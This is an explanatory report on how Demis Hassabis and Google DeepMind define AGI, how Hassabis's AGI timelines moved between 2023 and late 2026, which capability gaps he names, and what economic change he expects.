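# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on the pace of the AGI transition

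## What do Hassabis and Google DeepMind mean by AGI, and when do they expect it?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after careers in chess, video games and neuroscience. DeepMind set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches all human cognitive abilities. Its business plan was first to solve intelligence, then to use it to solve everything else. At a Stanford event, Hassabis recalled how investors reacted to the pitch: "People were quite confused. But we really meant it" (transcript in McDowell, 2026). By the first step he meant building AGI, and by the second he meant mainly answering the big open questions of science and medicine.

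Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In the spring of 2023, Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, reported that Google was merging its core AI research team with DeepMind under Hassabis as chief executive. That team was Google Brain, which Google DeepMind names as one of its two parent labs. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. The change came after several senior researchers had left and while the next flagship model was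 months late. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close. Since August, he has made his forecasts while working on AGI strategy and scientific applications, and he no longer runs model development day to day.

### Where each definition sets the bar

For Hassabis, AGI means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on his October 2026 interview with the Wall Street Journal. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same interview, adds that he expects AGI to differ from present models by thinking consistently and coming up with original ideas.

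He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A system would be trained only on what people knew up to 1911, to see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any physicist alive in 1911 could have passed, so the human ability Hassabis has in mind is at its peak, including the highest creativity. But a system might pass this test and still fail at things that most adults do without thinking, and by his own definition it would not yet be general.

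The DeepMind Institute uses nearly the same wording. Google DeepMind launched this platform for essays on AGI in September 2026. Its directors are Hassabis, Google executive James Manyika, and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and is its chief AGI scientist. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that their launch essay defines AGI as a system that can do everything the human brain can do cognitively. The directors acknowledge that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon.

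Other DeepMind researchers define AGI differently. *Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, uses five performance levels instead of a single threshold, so there can be up to five answers to when AGI will arrive, depending on the level meant. It also classifies systems as narrow or general. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" starts at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "virtuoso" starts at the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only emerging.

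In *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues define AGI as a system at roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with the "competent" step on the grid. The words "median" and "most" each put the bar well below Hassabis's. They fix the median at that of people today, because human performance rises as people get better tools. Since current models already outdo humans in many respects, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. When a system reaches this bar will therefore depend on how soon its weakest abilities improve, and further gains in what it already does best won't bring the date closer.

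The same report defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. They specify 2010 technology because experts with unlimited technology could build an ASI and give it the problem. A system that matches human experts in every area but does not surpass them falls between the report's AGI and its ASI.

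Behind both terms stands a formal measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It scores an agent $\pi$ by its performance on every computable task, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ runs over the tasks, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward on a task, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Nobody can compute this score exactly. Genewein and colleagues take from it only the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which AGI and ASI are two regions a long way apart. They set no exact threshold for either, so two careful people could disagree by a year or more about when AGI, in the report's sense, arrived.

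Legg, who co-wrote that report, distinguishes two levels of AGI. In an interview summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that. Under his proposed test, a system must first pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people then get months, with access to every detail of the system, to look for a weak point, and the system counts as AGI if they find none.

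In his latest statement, from September 2026, Legg told the Financial Times that he still saw a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. He was responding to Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had both declared that AGI was here after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. Legg thought that Astra, though impressive, did not meet even that definition.

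People who define AGI differently can place it in the past, in 2028 or in the 2030s without disagreeing much about the technology. Any system that is a full AGI in Legg's sense is also a minimal AGI, so the chance of full AGI by a given year cannot exceed the chance of minimal AGI by that year. Legg gives minimal AGI an even chance by 2028, so his odds for full AGI by then can be at most 50 percent, and a gap of three to six years between the two implies that they are a good deal lower. If minimal AGI did arrive in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034.

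In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, or roughly 2028 to 2029. His definition is close to Legg's *full* AGI, whereas Legg's 2028 date is for minimal AGI. The two founders' forecasts for full AGI are two to six years apart, though Legg may have shortened his timeline for full AGI since; the September report covers only minimal AGI. Differences in date and definition also complicate comparison with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Kanchwala notes that Amodei also spoke of two to three years, but he did so in January 2025, and about AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks".

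*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a DeepMind paper from March 2026, divides general intelligence into ten cognitive abilities so that each system gets a profile instead of a single grade, according to the blog post *DeepMind Just Defined AGI*. A summary by the training company Enterprise DNA describes the profiles of today's systems as "jagged" because the systems are better than most people at mathematics and factual recall but worse than the average person at learning from new experience and reading social situations.

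### Hassabis's dates

Hassabis usually gives his forecasts as a number of years from now, which makes them hard to compare. Adding that number to the date of the remark turns each forecast into a forecast window, a range of calendar years.

| When and where | What he forecast | Odds he gave | Forecast window |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Wall Street Journal conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | none | up to 2033 |
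| March 2025 | five to ten years | none | 2030–2035 |
| August 2025 | five to ten years | none | 2030–2035 |
| 2025, interview with WIRED | five to ten years | "maybe a 50 percent chance" | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026, Davos | longer than three to five years; accounts differ | unclear | unclear |
| February 2026, AI summit in India | five to eight years | none | 2031–2034 |
| April 2026, interview | within five years | "very good chance" | up to 2031 |
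| May–June 2026, Stanford | about 2030, plus or minus a year | none | 2029–2031 |
| 2026, occasion uncertain | three to five years | none | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026, WSJ Magazine | two to three years | none | 2028–2029 |

Some rows are better sourced than others. Bove quotes the 2023 remark at length, and the Stanford forecast appears in a transcript. The transcript is machine-generated and gives Hassabis's forecast for AGI as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", but he had just said that AGI was only a few years away, so the number must be 2030. Accounts that date this forecast to May and to June may well come from one talk, because his host mentioned a Google event of the same week and McDowell published the recording on 18 June. The April and October figures come from other outlets' reports of interviews.

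"Three to five years" is the hardest forecast to trace. Kanchwala and 澎湃新闻 both date it to earlier in 2026, but neither names an original interview. 澎湃新闻 also attributes the phrase to the Stanford talk, but the transcript has something else. At least some uses of the phrase may be paraphrases of "2030 plus or minus a year", which is three to five years away from mid-2026. Kanchwala found outlets citing longer windows for Davos and India, and calls the exact trajectory disputed.

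Hassabis's definition of AGI has also varied slightly. In 2023 he spoke of "very capable, very general systems". At Stanford he called AGI "this next version of really general artificial intelligence", which is looser than requiring a system to do everything the human mind can do. He gave that strict definition again with the October forecast, so a looser definition does not explain why that forecast is the shortest.

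The midpoint of the forecast windows in the table has moved more than three years earlier, with nearly all of the change coming within eight months of 2026. The midpoint was in the second half of 2032 in both the March 2025 forecast and the one from India eleven months later. It had moved to 2030 by the Stanford talk and to spring 2029 by October 2026. Headlines about the October interview suggest a steady change, which the table does not show.

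Before that, the forecast dates mostly moved later as time passed. In 2023 the outer limit was ten years away, in 2033, and in 2025 it was again ten years away, in 2035. Hassabis used the same words in March and August 2025, so the window moved five months later. To keep the same arrival dates, both numbers in a forecast have to fall by one each year, so "five to ten years" in March 2025 becomes "four to nine" in March 2026. Compared with that, the "five to eight years" forecast given in India made the latest date about a year earlier and the earliest date almost a year later, though a listener who heard only the numbers would have thought the timeline had shortened.

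The odds in these forecasts matter as much as the dates. In the same year, Hassabis said both "five to ten years" and "maybe a 50 percent chance" in five to ten years, and people quote the two as if they were one forecast. The first sounds like a best guess of around 2032 or 2033. The second is a weaker claim, most naturally read as even odds by 2035, with the other half left for later dates or never. In April 2026 he saw a very good chance within five years, that is, by the spring of 2031. Going from even odds by 2035 to a very good chance by 2031 is a large revision, which the change in wording from "five to ten" to "within five" understates. But "very good" could mean 65 percent or 90, and most of the other rows include no odds, so nobody will be able to score these forecasts properly.

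At Stanford, Hassabis explained what had changed in 2026 by pointing to AI agents and their use of tools, which had become useful in people's daily work that year. He said several things he had thought were "a bit further out" were now coming together, though he still saw a lot of work ahead. He continues to list abilities that current systems lack. In October he explained more briefly, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." This is a sensible way to revise a forecast, but it also shows how much one year's impressions can influence his estimate. The estimate moved by three years in eight months, so it was more uncertain than "plus or minus a year" suggests. In the Stanford talk, he also complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" about what AI will bring.

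Hassabis says that DeepMind's founders thought of AGI in 2010 as a twenty-year project, which would put it in 2030, and that they are on track. The Stanford forecast matches that date exactly, and the October window would bring AGI a year or two early. His 2025 forecasts match it only at their early end. If AGI arrived in 2033, the middle of that window, the project would be three years late. The Indian window does not include 2030. "On track" therefore describes his views since the spring of 2026 well, but his views of the year before only on a generous reading.

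Hassabis said at Stanford that success seemed "very improbable" back then, despite the twenty-year timeline. When DeepMind's first game-playing system went months without winning a single point at Pong, one of the simplest video games, he wondered whether the company was ten or even twenty years too early. The path to 2030 also changed. He said the only scientific surprise in fifteen years was how well a system could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world. Language models then became a commercial product, attracting heavy investment and many competitors. Hassabis said that, given the choice, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory, and that it would have arrived perhaps ten years later.

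## What does Hassabis say is still missing, and what does he call hype?

In 2026 Hassabis moved his AGI forecast closer, but he named much the same gaps in current systems. In January and April he listed continual learning, memory, long-term planning, world models, consistency and the invention of new hypotheses. His definition of AGI covers everything the human mind can do, so a single lasting gap would disqualify a system.

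### The missing abilities

Hassabis regards the lack of continual learning as a defining gap, because for him the "general" in AGI means general learning. Continual learning means learning from experience after training has ended, without losing earlier skills. A current model can look something up and reason about it, but the model itself does not change, and the knowledge is gone when the session closes. A new employee who learns how the firm files its invoices still knows it a month later, but a model needs the instructions again. The podcaster Alex Kantrowitz called this a "goldfish brain" in a January 2026 interview summarized in Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). DeepMind has closed the gap only in narrow settings such as board games. In an April interview with the podcast 20VC, according to the transcript on Versolexis, Hassabis said nobody had yet worked out how to add new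 knowledge to a system that took months to train. He thinks the brain does this partly in sleep, by replaying the day's memories and working some of them into what it already knows.

Models partly make up for this with long context windows, which let them take in more text at once. Hassabis finds that "a bit brute force" because everything goes in. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports from the Kantrowitz interview that the brain picks out what is important, while a model treats everything in its context alike, which is inefficient and expensive. With better memory, an assistant that had worked with someone for a year would remember a drug allergy and forget the small talk.

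People also plan on several time scales. Hassabis gives the example of someone who spends four years on a degree to get a better job within a decade. He says current systems can plan over only one time scale. A world model, an internal model of how an environment behaves, might help because a robot could use it to simulate many courses of action before moving. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses an early sign of such a model. Google's video generator Veo 3 had learned a kind of intuitive physics, such as how liquids flow and where shadows fall, just from videos.

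In April Hassabis said that consistency might be one of the biggest problems left. He uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that are excellent at some tasks and fail at others that look easier. A model may solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and then get elementary mathematics wrong because someone worded the question slightly differently, which would not happen to a human mathematician. As a practical consequence, he said in a Bloomberg interview summarized in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), people cannot hand a task over to an agent that does 95 percent of it well, because someone still has to find and fix the rest.

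The last gap Hassabis describes is creativity. He told Manyika that solving a hard problem is much easier than coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go with a move outside human strategy, but Hassabis would want an AGI to be able to invent a game as elegant as Go.

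### How many breakthroughs?

These gaps may not each need a separate solution. In the Bloomberg interview, Hassabis guessed that AGI still needs "one or two breakthroughs, maybe a small handful, less than five". He means advances as important as deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, or the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. DeepMind published its first deep reinforcement learning system in 2013, and Google published the transformer in 2017. At that pace, even two more would take most of a decade, though far more people and money are now devoted to the problem.

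Hassabis also gave even odds that transformers alone would be enough. That fits with "one or two breakthroughs" only if the number applies to the half of cases in which scaling falls short. The odds are rough. In the Kantrowitz interview that same week, he said that if pushed he would side with those who think new ideas are necessary, and in April he was back at 50/50. He is more confident that large language models will be part of the final system. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers them a dead end, a view Hassabis calls "clearly wrong". Hassabis says scaling them up still brings substantial returns, though a bit smaller than at first.

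### The Einstein test

In Hassabis's Einstein test, a system trained only on physics up to a cutoff year has to derive general relativity. Reports differ on the year. He told Manyika 1910, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him in February 2026 as saying 1911. Kanchwala and Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* also give 1911, and Zaruko places the remark in Bangalore on 17 February. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives 1901 and a different target, Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and $E = mc^2$. Hassabis may have used both versions, but his quoted words support 1910 or 1911, with general relativity as the goal.

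The test's difficulty depends on the cutoff year. By 1910 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which became the starting point of general relativity. A system with that cutoff would already have a good part of the insight. With a 1901 cutoff, it would have neither idea but would have some puzzling measurements to explain, such as the failure of every attempt to detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

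A language model that passed a clean Einstein test would prove Zahavy (2026) wrong. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity to separate three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws consequences from premises, induction generalizes from many observations, and abduction comes up with a new hypothesis to explain something. Einstein had too little data to find his theory by induction, and nobody can deduce a premise. Zahavy concludes that a language model given Einstein's premises could plausibly prove the theorems but is "structurally incapable" of the jump to the premises themselves. He proposes world models as the remedy.

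However, a clean test is hard to arrange. Today's leading models were all trained on text about relativity, so someone has to train a new one from scratch, and there is little old text to train it on. Michael Hla's model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (word fragments) of pre-1900 text, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, which puts frontier models at more than a trillion parameters. If such a small model fails, its size may be the only reason. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, but its training text runs to 1930, which is too late for either version of the test.

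Later knowledge also leaks in, for instance through a modern preface to an old book. A commenter in jekude's discussion *Talkie* pointed out that talkie's makers acknowledge major leaks and that the model has knowledge it should not have. An examiner who knows the answer can also give it away, for instance by asking about a person in a falling elevator.

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) proposed testing whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs in general. Using many cases would make a lucky pass less likely, but each case would need a set of older texts with no trace of the breakthrough. Hassabis would also look for new discoveries, which can't have leaked into the training data. He told Manyika that he would first want several new theories or conjectures that experts found meaningful, and then an exhaustive search for holes in the system.

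### Overhyped now, underrated later

Hassabis has criticized hype about both AI investment and how close AI is to AGI. In spring 2024 he told the Financial Times that the billions going into AI start-ups had brought hype and perhaps some grifting, as in crypto. At the All-In Summit in September 2025 he dismissed competitors' talk of PhD-level intelligence as nonsense, because the models had some skills at that level but still made simple mistakes. In January 2026 he criticized OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for suggesting that AGI had already "whooshed by", and said nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. In the same interview he said parts of the industry were probably in a bubble, citing first funding rounds of tens of billions of dollars for companies with no product or research. He exempted established companies whose existing business clearly gains from AI. He called Elon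 Musk's talk of a singularity, in which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control, "very premature".

In his broadest statement on hype, in the April interview, Hassabis said AI was "a bit overhyped" for that day and the coming year, but that people still greatly underrated what it would do over about ten years. Both can be true, since people may expect too much of 2027 and too little of 2036. Jagged intelligence is a reason to expect this pattern. As long as an agent gets only 95 percent of a task right, someone has to supervise it, so the savings are modest. Once it gets everything right, a company can hand over the whole task and save much more. People who judged AI by the disappointing first years would underrate its later effects.

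The short-term half of this claim now looks weak as a judgment about capability. Six months after making it in April, Hassabis shortened his own forecast to two to three years, which suggests that he too had underestimated near-term progress. The short-term half may still hold as a judgment about investment.

### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

Hassabis and Amodei discussed the road to AGI on stage at Davos in January 2026, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Amodei expected a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build better models. He thought AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, and he found it hard to see the whole process taking more than a few years. He acknowledged that AI could not speed up some parts of the loop, such as making chips.

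Hassabis, who still put AGI five to ten years away, agreed that AI could automate much of coding and mathematics, "partly because they're verifiable". Programs can be tested and proofs checked line by line, so errors can be found quickly. In natural science, checking an answer may require an experiment, which takes longer. He added that choosing the question was harder still and that there might be "one or two missing ingredients".

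Hassabis and Amodei both expected AI to succeed first in code and mathematics, but they disagreed about how much that would help in other fields. Amodei's argument requires only that AI programmers and researchers build a better AI, which can then take on chemistry, even if chemistry is unlike programming. Hassabis doubted that this loop of self-improvement would close so easily outside fields where results can be checked. In some of those other fields, he said, closing it might take AGI, and in robotics the hardware could slow everything down. He left open how much of natural science could be solved with engineering and mathematics.

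AlphaFold gives some support to each of them. It solved a famous problem in biology, so AI's success can carry over to nature. But it was trained on about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over thirty to forty years, with expensive equipment. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator, and a clear measure of success. Much of science lacks the data, and researchers there have to collect it in the laboratory before AI can help.

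Near the end of the session, Hassabis qualified his list, saying that world models and continual learning would have to work if self-improvement "doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its own". This brings him close to Amodei, who attributed their disagreement about dates to how soon AI can use its coding ability to improve itself.

### The list against the results of late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Three days after the release, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. Computer scientists had sought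 such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that the three credited an AI model with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

These results weaken the complaint about reasoning, which Hassabis had also made to Manyika, and to some extent the one about planning. The Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, and keeping an argument that long coherent takes a lot of organization, even with Alpöge guiding the approach for much of the way. This planning is still easier than choosing a degree, because the goal is fixed and Lean flags every error immediately.

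Neither result meets Hassabis's bar for creativity, because he had wanted a system that could pose a hypothesis like Riemann's, and AI only proved the one Riemann posed in 1859. But posing and solving are less distinct than he suggests. A long proof depends on intermediate statements that someone has to think of before anyone can prove them, and the spanning-tree algorithm needed ideas that experts had missed for decades. After November, it is hard to argue that AI cannot have original ideas in mathematics. Zahavy argues that it cannot find a new theory of nature, but that has not been tested.

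On consistency the evidence favors Hassabis, and much of it comes from his own lab. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four related ones. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right four times out of four within a family, they averaged 86 percent. Simple arithmetic explains most of the drop. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four out of four with probability

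$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89.$$

The best models therefore seem to make occasional mistakes almost anywhere, but there was no family in which they always failed. This is a milder fault than the jaggedness Hassabis describes, but it still makes it hard to hand tasks over to them. If each step had the same error rate, a twenty-step task would come out right only 54 percent of the time.

The jaggedness remains severe in vision, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in the exam. Extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 percent, and eight models all failed the same 461 of the 2,876 items in each of three runs. On *TuringSpace* (2026), which uses interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots, GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153.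 Most failures came from misreading the picture, especially its depth, and models often misread the results of their own actions.

Wrong predictions of how things would move caused only 10 to 13 of these failures for each of three leading models, so the failures don't prove that AI lacks world models. A system that misjudges where an object is will go wrong however well it understands motion, which leaves world models largely untested by these puzzles. None of these results measures continual learning or long-term memory either. Testing those would require following one system for weeks to see what it retained.

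Sceptics reply that such forecasts have often failed. In 1955 the founders of AI research proposed that ten people could make significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the industry. Zaruko expects the path through world models to take decades, if it leads to AGI at all. Several of the gaps are also old; researchers were already publishing on hierarchical planning in the early 1990s.

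Hassabis's own list adds to the doubt, because each further breakthrough AGI needs makes an early date less likely. If it needs three, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of coming in time, the chance of getting all three is 51 percent. An even chance that AGI needs no breakthroughs would raise the total to 76 percent at most, and only if scaling also delivered on schedule. But past failures are a better reason for wide error bars than for any particular later date. The Riemann hypothesis had stood for 167 years, and a problem's age has become a poor guide to how long it will last.

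## How large and how fast a change does Hassabis expect?

Hassabis says AGI will bring ten times as much change as the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that the change would be ten times bigger "and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reports in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*. On DeepMind's podcast in December, he replaced "maybe" with "probably" and said the change would be "more like unfolding over a decade than a century", according to the transcript in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*. He repeated the ten-year time scale in his April 2026 interview with 20VC, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. At Stanford in May he multiplied the two tens to get "a hundred X" and thought even that was probably an underestimate. In his July essay,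 *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he returned to the more tentative "perhaps".

### Ten times bigger, ten times faster

The comparison sounds exact, but it could mean growth of anything from about 2 to 100 percent a year. Suppose that the Industrial Revolution doubled output per head over a century. That is a round number for illustration, not an estimate of British growth. If output multiplies by $F$ over $T$ years, it grows each year by

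$$g = F^{1/T} - 1,$$

so a doubling in 100 years takes growth of 0.7 percent a year. A doubling adds 100 percent. Ten times that gain adds 1,000 percent, which makes output eleven times as large.

| Possible meaning | Output per head multiplies by | Time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Industrial Revolution itself | 2 | 100 years | 0.7% |
| Ten times the gain, at ten times the pace | 11 | 100 years | 2.4% |
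| The same gain in a tenth of the time | 2 | 10 years | 7.2% |
| Ten times the gain in a tenth of the time | 11 | 10 years | 27% |
| Ten successive doublings in a tenth of the time | 1,024 | 10 years | 100% |

The 2.4 percent reading fits the August 2025 wording well, though it may seem perverse. A change that is ten times as large and happens at ten times the speed takes just as long. The reading would also make for a dull forecast, since rich countries grew at close to that rate for much of the twentieth century.

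That reading no longer fits, because Hassabis now says the change will take a decade. Growth of 7.2 percent a year doesn't fit "a hundred X" either, since doubling in a decade instead of a century is only ten times as fast. Both remaining readings do fit. An elevenfold rise in ten years adds, on average, a hundred times as much per year as a doubling over a century. Ten doublings in ten years is also a hundred times as fast, at one doubling a year instead of one a century. The elevenfold rise is the more natural reading, because people who call one thing ten times as big as another rarely have compounding in mind. Even that would be unprecedented for a large economy, as China's grew about 10 percent a year in its fastest decades.

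The rates depend more on how Hassabis's claim is read than on the assumed rise in output per head during the Industrial Revolution. If output per head rose by only half in that period, the two fastest rates would be 20 and 50 percent.

Hassabis may mean something other than output. He used the word "impact" at Stanford and in the essay, and on the podcast he credited the Industrial Revolution with lower child mortality, modern medicine, better sanitation and the division between work and the rest of life. Some of these changes could not be repeated at ten times the size, since child mortality cannot fall by more than 100 percent. He does expect a richer world and writes of "enormous productivity gains and economic growth", but he gives no number.

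Hassabis told the Stanford audience that economists' doubts astound him. When they ask where AI shows up in GDP, he answers in McDowell's transcript that "it's 10 times the Industrial Revolution", followed by a plea to start planning. This only restates the claim they doubt. The comparison conveys how seriously he thinks people should prepare, but nobody can check it as a forecast until he says what is supposed to grow tenfold.

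### The foothills of the singularity

A change that takes only ten years could still begin gradually. In the Guardian interview, Hassabis said he didn't know whether AGI would arrive in "a single moment" and that it might be gradual, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*.

On 19 May 2026 Hassabis closed Google's developer conference by saying that we are in the foothills of the singularity. In January he had called Musk's talk of a singularity, in the sense of runaway self-improvement, very premature, but he uses the word himself to mean a period. Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that a few hours after the speech he called the singularity "the era that we're in". At Stanford, three days after the speech, he described it as the era around the arrival of AGI. By "foothills" he meant that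 this era was only beginning and that a lot of work remained. He imagined people looking back in about ten years and recognizing that they had been in the foothills.

Defined this way, the phrase implies little about the speed of change. If the singularity is the era around AGI, and AGI is a few years away, then we are in its foothills whether the change ahead is gradual or rapid. Hassabis chose the line deliberately, after some debate at Google. He told the Stanford audience that society needed to hear it because there was not long to prepare.

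Growth of 27 percent a year would double output about every three years, which does not require a sudden break. Recursive self-improvement, the loop that Amodei expects, could make the change more abrupt. In the July essay, Hassabis writes that self-improving systems are "on the horizon" and that people will need robust safeguards to keep control of them. He does not estimate how quickly they would improve.

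### Can society change in ten years?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of what Hassabis says about the technology. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. If they are right, the transformation could take several decades even if AGI arrives in 2028.

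Hassabis's own account of the Industrial Revolution supports them. On the podcast he said that it took roughly a century, dislocated different parts of the labor force, and required people to create new organizations, such as unions, to restore a balance. If much of that century went into adapting, better machines alone will not shorten the process to a decade. Electricity, to which he compares AGI in the essay, also took decades to adapt to. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories made their large productivity gains from electric motors only in the 1920s, after their owners had rearranged production around the motors.

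AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Hassabis pointed out at Stanford that anyone can use roughly what the leading labs have, a few months later. Three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold. He also told the Guardian that before ChatGPT nobody, including OpenAI, had fully understood how much people would use a chatbot, so insiders can underestimate adoption too. An AGI in his sense could also do some of the adapting itself, because it could do the kind of thinking that managers and engineers did over the forty years they took to get the most out of electric motors.

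Some delays would remain even then. AlphaFold cut the time to find a protein's structure from years to seconds, and Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that builds on it, hopes to shorten drug discovery from years to months. But a trial to test whether patients live five years longer takes at least five years, however quickly someone found the drug.

The economic effects are small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in November that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, and that the accompanying stock market boom brought the total gain to about 0.6 percent. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The total is smaller than one year's growth in the illustrative Industrial Revolution above, and it comes mostly from investment in AI and enthusiasm about it, with little yet from its use.

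Furman's figures show how abruptly growth would have to pick up, but they don't refute Hassabis, who ties his decade of change to AGI and doesn't think AGI exists yet. If AGI came at the start of 2029 and output per head then rose elevenfold in ten years at a steady rate, it would double before the end of 2031. A slower start would require faster growth later in the decade.

### Jobs and radical abundance

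Hassabis expects work to change as much as it did when people left farms for factories. He told the Stanford students that for at least the next ten years, people who master AI will be almost "super powered", and that there may be more small ventures and fewer big companies, though he said he didn't know. On the podcast he said new economic systems might be necessary. He thought a universal basic income could be part of the answer, but that there might be better ideas, such as giving people credits to vote on how their community spends its money. They might choose between a playground and an extra classroom, and people whose choices turned out well would have more influence next time.

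Beyond this he sees "radical abundance", with nearly free energy from fusion and resources no longer limiting what people can do. That may be some way off, since Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reported in February that the renaissance would follow a shakeout of 10 or 15 years, which puts it between 2036 and 2041. The decade of change would then be mostly disruption, with most of the rewards coming at its end or later.

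Higher output would not by itself make most people better off. Suppose 100 villagers each produce and consume one unit, and then one of them gets machines that make another 1,000. The village's output rises elevenfold, but if the owner keeps all the extra output, the other 99 have no more than before, and they are worse off if they also lose their jobs to the machines. Hassabis agrees that the benefits must not go to just a few companies or nations, but he told the Guardian that fair distribution was "more of a political question". When the interviewer asked how people could avoid surrendering economic power to whoever controls the AI, he skipped the hardest step, which is getting the abundance shared well, and described what would happen afterward. PC Gamer found this naive.

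### A slower path and a standards body

At Stanford, Hassabis said the slower, CERN-like path he would have preferred didn't have to delay the benefits, because researchers could have split off specialized systems like AlphaFold along the way. But he said the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all the labs took more time, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind the others. He therefore thinks governments have to be involved, though he considers ordinary regulation too slow. A rule from two years ago would already be "ancient history", and it might target a danger that had turned out not to matter.

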